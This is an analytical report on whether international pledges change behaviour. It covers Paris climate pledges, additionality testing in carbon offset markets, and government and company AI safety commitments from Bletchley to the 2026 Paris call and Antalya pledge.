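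Some of the fall in projected warming comes from changes in method. Between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, projected warming under the pledges dropped by about 0.3°C. Updated methods accounted for a third of that drop, and the coming US withdrawal was expected to cancel another third. That left about 0.1°C from everything else, and IIASA concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". Ten years of changes in method could have added to the total fall or hidden part of it.

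Cheaper technology explains more of the change, but how much is unclear. Hale reports that the cost of solar cells fell by 75 per cent between 2010 and 2015, mostly before governments had finished negotiating the Paris Agreement. Countries would have built more solar power even without the agreement, so a fair baseline has to include that growth.

UNEP's headline figures do not divide the fall in projected warming between policy and technology, and there may be no correct way to do it. Suppose subsidies alone would have cut a country's emissions by 4 units and cheaper solar panels alone by 6, but together they cut 15. The extra 5 units required both. The subsidies may also have helped make the panels cheaper, and cheaper panels may have made politicians more willing to support clean power. Paris could deserve some credit at each step, but the fall alone cannot show how much.

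### Do shallow agreements become deep?

Downs and his colleagues doubted that agreements that begin softly usually lead to serious commitments. They compared fourteen such agreements with seven that started smaller and stricter, and found that the median agreement in the stricter group was 53 per cent deeper on their crude scale. The difference remained after they allowed for the number of members.

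The smaller agreements' membership grew by an average of 308 per cent, roughly quadrupling. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom examine which states an agreement should admit, and in what order. Downs thinks it can be better to begin with the keenest states and let others join when their circumstances change. He suggests that European integration might have taken much longer if France and Germany had waited until Britain was comfortable.

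The choice depends on which kind of agreement improves faster. In the earlier example, forty countries cutting 4 units each cut as much in total as ten cutting 16 each. If the smaller group gains one member a year, its total grows by 16 units a year. The larger group can keep up only if each of its forty members cuts another 0.4 units every year.

This is a serious challenge to the case for starting with shallow agreements, but the evidence is weak. Twenty-one agreements is a small sample, and the depth score may include changes that would have happened anyway. A group that starts with the most willing states may change more because its members are willing, and controlling for group size does not rule that out. Downs also accepts that a small group can achieve almost nothing if the countries causing the problem are outside it.

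The acid-rain regime is the best counterexample in this literature. It began with a vague convention that almost anyone could sign and later set detailed national limits. But only a core group moved ahead with each protocol, while a sizeable number of states held back, and in much of Europe Community law supplied the enforcement that the regime lacked. The broad convention kept all the members in talks, but the harder commitments came from something closer to Downs's smaller group.

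### Which mechanisms need deeper pledges?

Some of these mechanisms could keep working even if pledges never became deep. Trained officials, better information and cheaper technology can reduce what a country would choose to emit, so that it keeps its pledge easily and by a growing margin. The compliance record would look the same if the pledge had been easy from the start. Evidence that the pledge changed behaviour therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a cheap emissions cut that officials discovered while preparing a report, or an investment that a company made because it expected governments to keep their word.

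A pledge can also protect against reversal without being tightened, but that protection has no effect until a government wants to do more than the pledge allows. Nobody can tell from the years before then whether it would work.

Supporters of public comparison and repeated review, by contrast, predict that pledges will become more ambitious. If several rounds pass and pledges still require little beyond the baseline, that prediction has failed. The head of UNEP said in 2025 that governments had made three attempts under the Paris Agreement and had missed each time. By the end of that September, only 60 parties, with 63 per cent of the world's emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, so the third round was far from complete. But the slack in Türkiye's 2035 pledge already counts against the prediction.

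## How do carbon markets test whether an action would have happened anyway?

Carbon markets pay for emission cuts, so the people who run them have to decide whether each project would have gone ahead without the money. Officials have made thousands of these decisions since the early 2000s, and researchers have checked many of them.

An offset credit certifies that a project has prevented the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. A company or country with an emissions limit can buy the credit and emit one more tonne. If the project needed the money from credits to go ahead, the tonne it prevented cancels out the buyer's extra tonne. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the buyer's extra tonne makes global emissions higher than they would have been without the trade.

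The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) has been the largest offset scheme. It let projects in developing countries sell credits to countries with emissions limits. CDM host countries had no limits of their own, unlike the hosts of joint-implementation projects, so their governments did not have to make up for false credits.

### Five tests for one wind farm

A hypothetical company wants to build a $50 million wind farm. The farm would generate 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and replace grid electricity that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the company applies for 90,000 credits a year. The UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, part of the rulebook for the carbon market under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, sets out the tests such a project may face.

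If a law already requires the company to build the wind farm, the credits can't be the reason for building it. The same applies if the law sets a fixed quota for wind power, because another company would fill the quota if this one didn't. But a country's general emissions target does not count as a legal requirement, so a project can earn credits for a cut that helps meet a target its government has already set.

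The main test is whether the project would pay without credits. Suppose the company expects the farm to earn $5.48 million a year after running costs for 20 years. That is a return of 9 per cent, and investors want 10. Credits sold at $5 each would add $450,000 a year and raise the return to about 10.1 per cent, so the farm is worth building only with the credits. The company also has to show that the return without credits would stay below 10 per cent even if costs or income were somewhat better than expected. A farm this close to 10 per cent might fail that check even though it needs the money from credits.

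Some projects would pay for themselves but still don't happen. For example, a family may be unable to borrow the price of an efficient stove, even if the stove would soon save them that much on fuel. A "barrier" test covers such cases, but the Article 6.4 rules mostly reserve it for households and small organisations. The wind company would have to include its high interest rates in the investment calculation instead.

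Applicants who use the investment or barrier test must also show that their project is not common practice. If most new power stations in the region are already wind farms, it is hard to believe that another wind farm needs money from carbon credits to get built.

Regulators can replace these three tests with a benchmark, and approve any project that performs better than a set threshold for its sector. Benchmarks suit standard products such as electricity. But a wind farm emits nothing while it runs, so it would beat any emissions threshold, even where wind was the cheapest power available and the farm would probably have been built anyway. The rules therefore require evidence that projects with better scores are more likely to be additional, and a threshold at which a project is at least 90 per cent likely to be additional.

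### How the wrong projects get approved

The company knows more about its wind farm than the regulator does. Öko-Institut's *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* describes this gap in knowledge as inherent to crediting schemes. Suppose the farm would earn $5.9 million a year, a return of slightly more than 10 per cent. If the company forecasts 7 per cent less income, the farm will appear to need credits. Under the Article 6.4 rules, the company's figures must match those it gave its managers and lenders. That should help, because a low forecast makes it harder to raise money.

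Under the CDM, companies also chose and paid the auditors who checked their applications. The CDM's board could suspend a careless auditor, but an auditor known for rejecting projects would lose clients.

Even a project that needs credits can claim too many. If the grid electricity that the wind farm replaces emits only 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a third of the farm's credits are false. Developers may also be able to choose among several acceptable ways to calculate a baseline, and will tend to pick the one that gives them the most credits. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* encourages standard baselines for this reason.

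### Why a fairly accurate test can fail

Suppose 1,000 projects apply for credits and only 100 are additional. Suppose also that the regulator's test correctly classifies 80 per cent of the additional projects and 80 per cent of the others.

| | Additional | Not additional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 80 | 180 | 260 |

Only 80 of the 260 approved projects, or 31 per cent, are additional. The regulator judges most applications correctly, but so many are not additional that, even with a modest error rate, it approves more non-additional projects than additional ones. If half the applicants were additional, the same test would approve 400 additional projects and 100 non-additional ones, so 80 per cent of the approved projects would be additional.

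If only 100 of 1,000 applicants have additional projects, it is very hard to ensure that 90 per cent of approved projects are additional. A regulator that accepted 80 of those 100 could accept only nine of the other 900, so it would have to judge the 900 correctly 99 per cent of the time.

The mix of applicants also depends on the price of credits, because a fall in price drives away the additional projects first. The wind farm in the example needs about $4.40 a credit, so if the price fell to $2, the company would drop the project and not apply. A company that was going to build anyway would still apply as long as the credits covered the cost of the paperwork.

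### What researchers found

Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) assessed the CDM for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* They judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver cuts that were both additional and not overstated. These projects could supply 73 per cent of the credits expected between 2013 and 2020. Only 2 per cent of projects were likely to meet both conditions. Wind and hydroelectric projects did especially badly, according to *Clean Development Mechanism*, a summary by INFRAS, one of the institutes involved.

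Cames and colleagues mostly judged types of project by their economics and the rules they followed, so the 85 per cent is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. In a 2017 letter to two of the researchers, the International Emissions Trading Association, an industry group, objected that the CDM had steadily improved and that its benefits far outweighed its shortcomings. That could be true even if most of the credits were false, since the scheme also brought money and experience to developing countries. But it would not help a buyer who had emitted more by relying on those credits.

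Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, tested additionality without relying on developers' forecasts. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them registered with the CDM. They then looked for registered farms that should have been more profitable than a competitor built without credits. If investors were willing to build the less profitable farm without credits, they would very likely have built the more profitable one without them too.

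By this test, at least 52 per cent of the approved credits went to wind farms that would very likely have been built anyway. The figure is a minimum because a farm can fail the test only if the data include a suitable competitor. But a farm that looks profitable may have had problems missing from the data, such as a dispute over land. The London School of Economics said of an earlier version of the paper that, at this rate, the CDM may have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. That estimate applies a finding about Indian wind farms to every kind of CDM project, and other research suggests that the kinds differ a great deal.

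The broadest comparison is by Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits issued to these projects represented real cuts:

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
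|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant cut |
| Improved forest management | No significant cut |

These projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. The average for the rest could be better or worse. The finding for wind also doesn't prove that no wind farm needed credits, since an effect can be too small to distinguish from chance.

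### Forests and waste gas

Forest projects earn credits by preventing deforestation that would otherwise have happened, so their credits depend heavily on how much deforestation the developer predicts. *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic control to compare 12 projects with similar unprotected areas. In their baselines, the developers consistently assumed more deforestation than took place in the comparison areas, partly because they didn't account for a fall in deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years.

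*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) applied the method to 26 projects in six countries. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed. These results depend on how well the comparison areas match the projects. If loggers were about to move into a project's forest but not into its comparison areas, the method would understate how much deforestation the project prevented.

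The problem with HFC-23 projects was instead that credits rewarded factories for producing more of the gas. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making a refrigerant, and it warms the climate so strongly that a factory could earn about 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. Destroying it was cheap, but few factories would have done so without credits, so these projects were usually additional. However, a factory that would otherwise have made 100 tonnes of the gas could make 130, burn it all and claim 351,000 credits for the extra 30 tonnes.

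The CDM limited how much waste gas a factory could claim for each tonne of refrigerant. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that all the joint-implementation projects they studied increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas. An additionality test doesn't detect this, because the factories wouldn't have burned the gas without the credits. The error is in the baseline, which a factory can raise by producing more waste.

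### The new rules under the Paris Agreement

The supervisory body of the Article 6.4 market, the successor to the CDM, adopted standards for additionality and baselines in 2025. A revised additionality standard took effect in May 2026. The body tried to correct for inflated baselines by requiring every baseline to be lower than a cautious estimate of business as usual. If a developer bases the estimate on past emissions, the first year's baseline must fall by at least 10 per cent of the project's expected emissions cut, and by more if the estimate is very uncertain. After that, the baseline must usually fall each year by at least 1 per cent of its starting level.

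For the wind farm, this rule would reduce the credits from 90,000 to 81,000 in the first year and by at least 900 more each year after that. By the fourth year, its income from credits would fall below the roughly $393,000 a year it needs to reach a 10 per cent return. The company might then decide not to build. A company that was going to build anyway would earn less. Reducing everyone's credits makes up for some of the exaggeration, but it can drive out projects that need the money.

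Countries that host projects now have more reason to be careful, because a cut they sell to another country no longer counts towards their own target. But this safeguard fails if the host's target has enough slack, as happened with Ukraine's joint-implementation credits. Türkiye's target appears to have that much slack.

UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) announced the first credits in February 2026, for a project that gives efficient cookstoves to households in Myanmar. The supervisory body's chair said that more cautious calculations had produced about 40 per cent fewer credits than the CDM's method would have, and that each credit represented a real tonne of emission reductions.

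The campaign group Carbon Market Watch disagrees. Its *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) estimates that the project will receive just under 650,000 credits for cuts of about 90,000 tonnes, roughly seven times as many as it should. The group says this is mainly because the project's calculation ignores how often families keep using their old stoves alongside the new ones. This is a campaign group's estimate, but Probst and colleagues also found that cookstove projects had received far more credits than their emissions cuts justified.

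The checks on the project, which had distributed nearly a million stoves, were also limited. In October 2026, 130 organisations asked the supervisory body to suspend the credits. Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026) reports their complaint that the auditors relied on 22 online interviews and made no site visits because of security risks after Myanmar's military coup.

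The Myanmar project is a poor test of the new standards, because it began under the CDM and still uses one of the CDM's calculation methods. Its credits are for stove use in 2021 and early 2022, before the new market could have influenced anyone, though the developer may have been counting on CDM credits at the time. More than 165 other CDM projects are moving to the new market. The first method written for that market covers landfill gas, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*. A fair test will have to wait for projects that follow such methods from the start.

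### Strict tests or loose ones?

A regulator can reject more bad projects by demanding stronger proof, but it will then reject more good ones too. Suppose a stricter test accepts only 40 of the 100 additional projects in the earlier example, and nine of the 900 others. If each project earns one credit, and each buyer uses it to emit one more tonne, the results are:

| | Loose test | Strict test |
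|---|---|---|
| Additional projects approved | 80 | 40 |
| Other projects approved | 180 | 9 |
| Share of credits that are real | 31% | 82% |
| Rise in global emissions | 180 tonnes | 9 tonnes |

The strict test rejects 60 good projects. This doesn't raise emissions, because buyers who can't get credits have to make the cuts themselves, but it makes those cuts more expensive. If a credit costs $10 and cutting a tonne at home costs $50, each real credit saves the buyer $40.

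A false credit would waste only $10 if the buyer then made the missing emissions cut at home. On that assumption, the loose test saves buyers $1,400 overall and the strict one $1,510, so the two are nearly equal. If half the applicants were additional and each test kept its error rates, the loose test would save $15,000 and the strict one only $7,950. In practice, buyers don't make up for false credits, because nobody can be sure which ones are false. This is a strong reason to use a strict test when credits allow someone to emit more.

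Malte Toetzke, one of Probst's co-authors, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that credits can be valuable for projects that are otherwise hard to finance. He expects that limiting credits to such projects would raise credit prices, which would encourage companies to cut their own emissions instead of buying credits.

The case for a strict test is weaker if buyers pay for projects without claiming the right to emit more. Mistaken approvals then waste money but don't add to emissions, while rejecting a good project loses a cut that nobody else has to make instead. At $10 a credit, each real tonne would cost $32.50 under the loose test and about $12 under the strict one, but the loose test would deliver twice as many real tonnes.

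## What have governments and companies pledged on AI, and how much was already planned?

Most AI pledges contain no number, so their depth is harder to judge than that of a carbon offset, where a regulator can count tonnes and ask to see the company's accounts. The best way to judge a pledge is usually to compare what the signatories promised with what they were already doing or had already announced. This comparison can understate a pledge's depth, because a government may adopt a policy early to have something to show at a summit, much as some states may have cut sulphur in anticipation of the Helsinki Protocol. It can also overstate the depth, because companies have plans they never announce.

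### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement

The "AI Paris Agreement" that Palacio proposes would go well beyond the climate treaty it is named after. Countries would agree on definitions of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), thresholds for closer scrutiny and standards for evaluating models. They would also protect model weights, the learned numbers that someone could copy to steal a model. Incident reporting would be mandatory, and independent testers would examine any system that posed risks in areas such as cybersecurity or biological safety. Political bodies could impose consequences when countries or companies ignored their commitments.

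Those consequences could lead governments to write looser pledges, for the same reason that a stricter pass-or-fail review does. Palacio's design partly avoids this, because a government can't loosen a reporting or testing rule that is the same for everyone. She also wants mechanisms to assess the impact of commitments, which would require a baseline, but she doesn't explain how to estimate one.

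The Harvard International Review essay is more doubtful, warning that states under the Paris Agreement can set goals they can't meet or commit to too little. They may also avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The countries that contribute most to AI risk might stay out of an AI agreement, as the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. According to the essay, most experts who compare AI with climate change would prefer a body like the IPCC, which assesses research, to a treaty.

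No government has adopted either idea. The main texts so far are much looser:

| Text | Who signed | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No enforcement mechanism |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Each company publishes its own safety framework |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | No binding commitments |
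| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of about 20 countries and of the European Commission | Proposes exploring a UN body to enable verification |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Outside auditors |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Public test results, but no announced timetable or sanctions |
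| Antalya AI Pledge, November 2026 | 11 governments and dozens of other organisations | Stocktake at each climate summit until 2030 |

### What governments have signed

The Bletchley signatories, who included the United States and China, agreed that people should make and use AI "in a manner that is safe". The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the signatories would introduce risk-based policies, including transparency and testing, and set up a scientific network. Computer Weekly quotes them as being particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

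Much of this was already under way. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered companies working on AI that affects security to disclose safety data to the government. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The summit more likely influenced the scientific work, which led to an international report on AI safety. A panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the report in January 2025, and it would probably not have existed in that form without the summit.

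The United States and China were among the first to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the later total at 91 countries and international organisations. It is hard to see how a government could break the declaration, because much of the text refers to voluntary principles and "playbooks" on matters such as training workers and building efficient AI infrastructure. In the earlier example, an inspector could subtract State A's emissions from its pledge. The declaration sets no figure that would allow a similar calculation, so neither compliance nor depth has a clear meaning.

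The loose wording may have helped to attract signatures, but it can't fully explain them. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, which wasn't binding either. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that Britain cited its national interest, while the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

The September 2026 call is more specific, though it mostly asks others to act. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it as the UN General Assembly met. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious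 incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that could write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI reaches certain capability levels.

The governments best placed to impose these rules did not sign. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed at the launch. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Part of the call restated existing law for the EU members that signed, because the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Most of the other signatories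 have no frontier developer to restrain, though their support could pressure countries that do.

### The US–China channel

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi on 25 September, the United States and China both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement.

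In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that their direct alert channel was still in development on 12 November.

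None of this limits what either country may build. The channel is like the procedures for emergencies at sea, which countries follow without enforcement, so using it regularly would be poor evidence of restraint. The comparison is imperfect because a government might prefer to hide an embarrassing accident.

The channel could still change behaviour at home. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. If a government introduced a reporting requirement to make the channel work, the promise, though modest, would have had a real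 effect.

### What companies have signed

Company pledges should be assessed separately from government pledges. A company can promise to test its own model, while a government that wants models tested usually has to pass a law or persuade companies to test them. A company's pledge is also weak evidence of its government's restraint, because the government may be encouraging the same company to build faster.

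On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

Some of this was already planned or in place. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had promised to match it. OpenAI's board had also set up a safety committee in 2024. The accord could still add something for these two companies, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its procedures may do a different job from an evaluator who tests its models.

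Both governments and companies signed the Paris call of 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither Britain, Japan nor the United States is on the list.

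The developers promised to inform the public about their systems' capabilities and known risks, help independent experts evaluate those systems, and set up ways to shut them down. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

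How much change this requires depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing reports on the risks of their main models, and in August 2024 they had agreed to let a US government institute test new models before release. Five of the ten companies, including those two, had also signed the Seoul commitments. Independent evaluation may be a bigger change for the other five, including the image-generation company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

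The governments' pledges also vary in how much they add. The governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, but the European Commission had already opened one in 2025 for breaches of the AI Act, so Finland, France and the Netherlands had less to add than Canada or Bahrain. The common repository looks like the newest part of the text, and outsiders will easily see whether anyone builds it.

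### The Antalya AI Pledge

The closest example of pledge-and-review for AI is a pledge on its environmental impact. The Turkish presidency of the COP31 climate summit and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched it in Antalya on 16 November 2026. It covers cleaner power and more efficient infrastructure for AI, responsible design and purchasing, reporting on environmental impacts, and support for using AI to address climate change.

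The AI pledge launched at the Antalya climate summit is "voluntary and non-prescriptive", and its objectives "create no new obligations", according to the text quoted in The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Governments and other organisations endorse it through separate annexes. Companies and other non-government endorsers must choose at least one commitment, and the ITU publishes the list of endorsers. Endorsers take stock at each annual climate summit from COP32 in 2027 until 2030.

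Only seven governments had signed the AI climate pledge by its launch date, according to UDN's *COP31／首份AI氣候承諾正式公布 台企觀望中、美中政府都缺席*, and neither Türkiye nor Australia, which presided over the negotiations, was among them. By the end of the summit, 11 had signed, including Türkiye, Brazil, Germany and South Korea (Discover Magazine, 2026). The United States and China did not sign, and Alibaba was the only big technology company that did.

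Because endorsers choose from a menu, their choices show which promises they found easiest to make. UDN counted what the 73 endorsers other than governments had chosen:

| Commitment | Endorsers who chose it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Train people in AI | 47 | 64% |
| Require disclosure from suppliers | 32 | 44% |
| Disclose the environmental impact of their own AI | 18 | 25% |
| Provide funding | 7 | 10% |

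UDN concludes that most endorsers preferred undemanding commitments, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Nearly twice as many were willing to demand disclosure from suppliers as to disclose their own impacts. But many of the endorsers were telecoms companies, start-ups, think tanks and campaign groups. An organisation that buys AI instead of building it can question its suppliers but has little of its own to disclose, and a small charity can't fund anyone else. The table would be better evidence of under-pledging if it covered only companies with large data centres.

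Alibaba is one such company. In 2021 it announced that it aimed to make its own operations carbon neutral by 2030. At the launch, an Alibaba Cloud executive repeated that target and said that clean electricity already supplied 73.6 per cent of the power for the data centres the company had built itself. If Alibaba counts the same target towards the Antalya pledge, it could report excellent progress every year even if the pledge changed nothing.

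Amazon did not sign, but at about the same time it announced a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030, according to the Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech*. A researcher who compared signatories with companies like Amazon might find little difference, even if both groups were reducing the carbon intensity of their electricity. Like India's climate target, Amazon's allows emissions to grow. If Amazon met the target but tripled its electricity use over the same period, its emissions from electricity would rise by 5 per cent.

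Critics doubt that the pledge will achieve much. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels warned that it could become a green label for the status quo, and Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute said it lacked accountability mechanisms. Yet even its light requirements may have deterred some companies. People in Taiwan's technology industry told UDN that companies wanted to assess the pledge fully before signing, partly because signatories must file a progress report every year.

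Nobody can measure compliance until the first stocktake. The ITU could make it more useful by asking each endorser now which of its commitments were company policy before the launch, while the answer is still easy to check.

### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

The record on older company pledges is far from perfect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing, security and research. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

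A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may have protected its weights well but said little about it, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing.

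The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison, because they set a deadline for a document that outsiders could look for. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most capable models before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Some already had one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed the published frameworks in March 2025, and its list divides the original signatories as follows:

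| First framework | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| After the summit, by March 2025 | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Not on METR's list | 6 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

A month after the deadline, ten of the 16 companies (63 per cent) had kept the promise, if we count xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI said it would revise the draft within three months, but it missed that date too and published the final version in August 2025. Some of the other six companies may have had internal policies or documents that METR did not count as frameworks, and including these would raise the rate.

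The first three companies' frameworks aren't evidence that signing caused anything, though Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit and may have been preparing for it. The best evidence of an effect comes from the other seven companies, six of which published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have all planned to finish that month anyway, so the commitment very probably affected when they published.

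It is less clear that the Seoul commitment affected whether companies published frameworks. During the same months, officials and experts were drafting an EU code of practice that called for similar frameworks, and the companies could see that European law would soon expect them. Without the commitment, several might have published later in 2025, in which case it brought publication forward by only a few months. The companies that signed may also have already been more willing to write a framework. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that had not signed, was missing from METR's list, but it differed from the signatories in too many ways to be a fair comparison.

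A company can also publish a framework without holding anything back. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides what level of risk would be intolerable, as a government sets its own target in its NDC, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that level. If it sets the limit well above any risk its next few models could pose, it can keep the promise without delaying any of them.

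## What happens to AI pledges when national priorities change?

A change in a government's priorities is a useful test of how much its pledges required. If a pledge constrained the government, officials who want to abandon it should have to do something visible, such as argue with other signatories, amend a law or accept a loss. The pledge probably required very little if they can drop the policy overnight without clearly breaking a promise.

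American and British priorities on AI changed in 2025, when officials began to talk less about safety and more about growth and national security.

### The 2025 reversals

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) also revoked many other Biden orders, and blamed the previous government for "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". The revocation removed the requirement for AI companies to disclose safety data. The United States had promised risk-based policies in the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration didn't specify which ones, so it is hard to say that Trump broke that promise.

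In March, Trump reported the revocation to Congress under two emergency-powers laws, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). American law required that report, but the Bletchley Declaration gave the other signatories no similar right to an explanation.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February, so they could not fail to comply with it. Refusing to sign a pledge therefore damages the compliance record less than signing it and then ignoring it.

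Both countries then renamed the institutes they had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names alone don't show whether either government had retreated, since a renamed office can carry on the same work or quietly drop what its founders promised.

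### The British institute

The British institute's new remit excluded bias and freedom of speech and added a team to study criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". The remit could change without changing the work if the institute had done little on bias, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

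In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves or from people who misuse them.

The institute's leaders published accounts of its work before and after the change. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) described its position in November 2024, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described it thirteen months later.

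| | November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested since 2023 | 16 | More than 30 by December 2025 |
| Subjects | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous AI, safeguards, effects on society | The same security subjects, plus crime; no focus on bias or free speech |
| Model access | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those taking part | Agreements with the major developers |
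| Published results | Methods and lessons, with many results kept private | First public analysis of trends across models |
| Legal status | Government plans a statutory footing | Part of the Cabinet Office |

The AI Security Institute tested 16 models in its first year and at least 15 in the next thirteen months, so the total roughly doubled but the pace of testing probably changed little. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was a bigger change, because it gave the public its first overview of two years of results.

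Other work grew as well. DSIT (2026), the science department that then ran the AI Security Institute, reported that the institute's technical staff had grown to more than 100. The institute says it receives £66 million a year, but that figure alone doesn't show whether its budget rose. By February 2026, a programme it runs had £27 million for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

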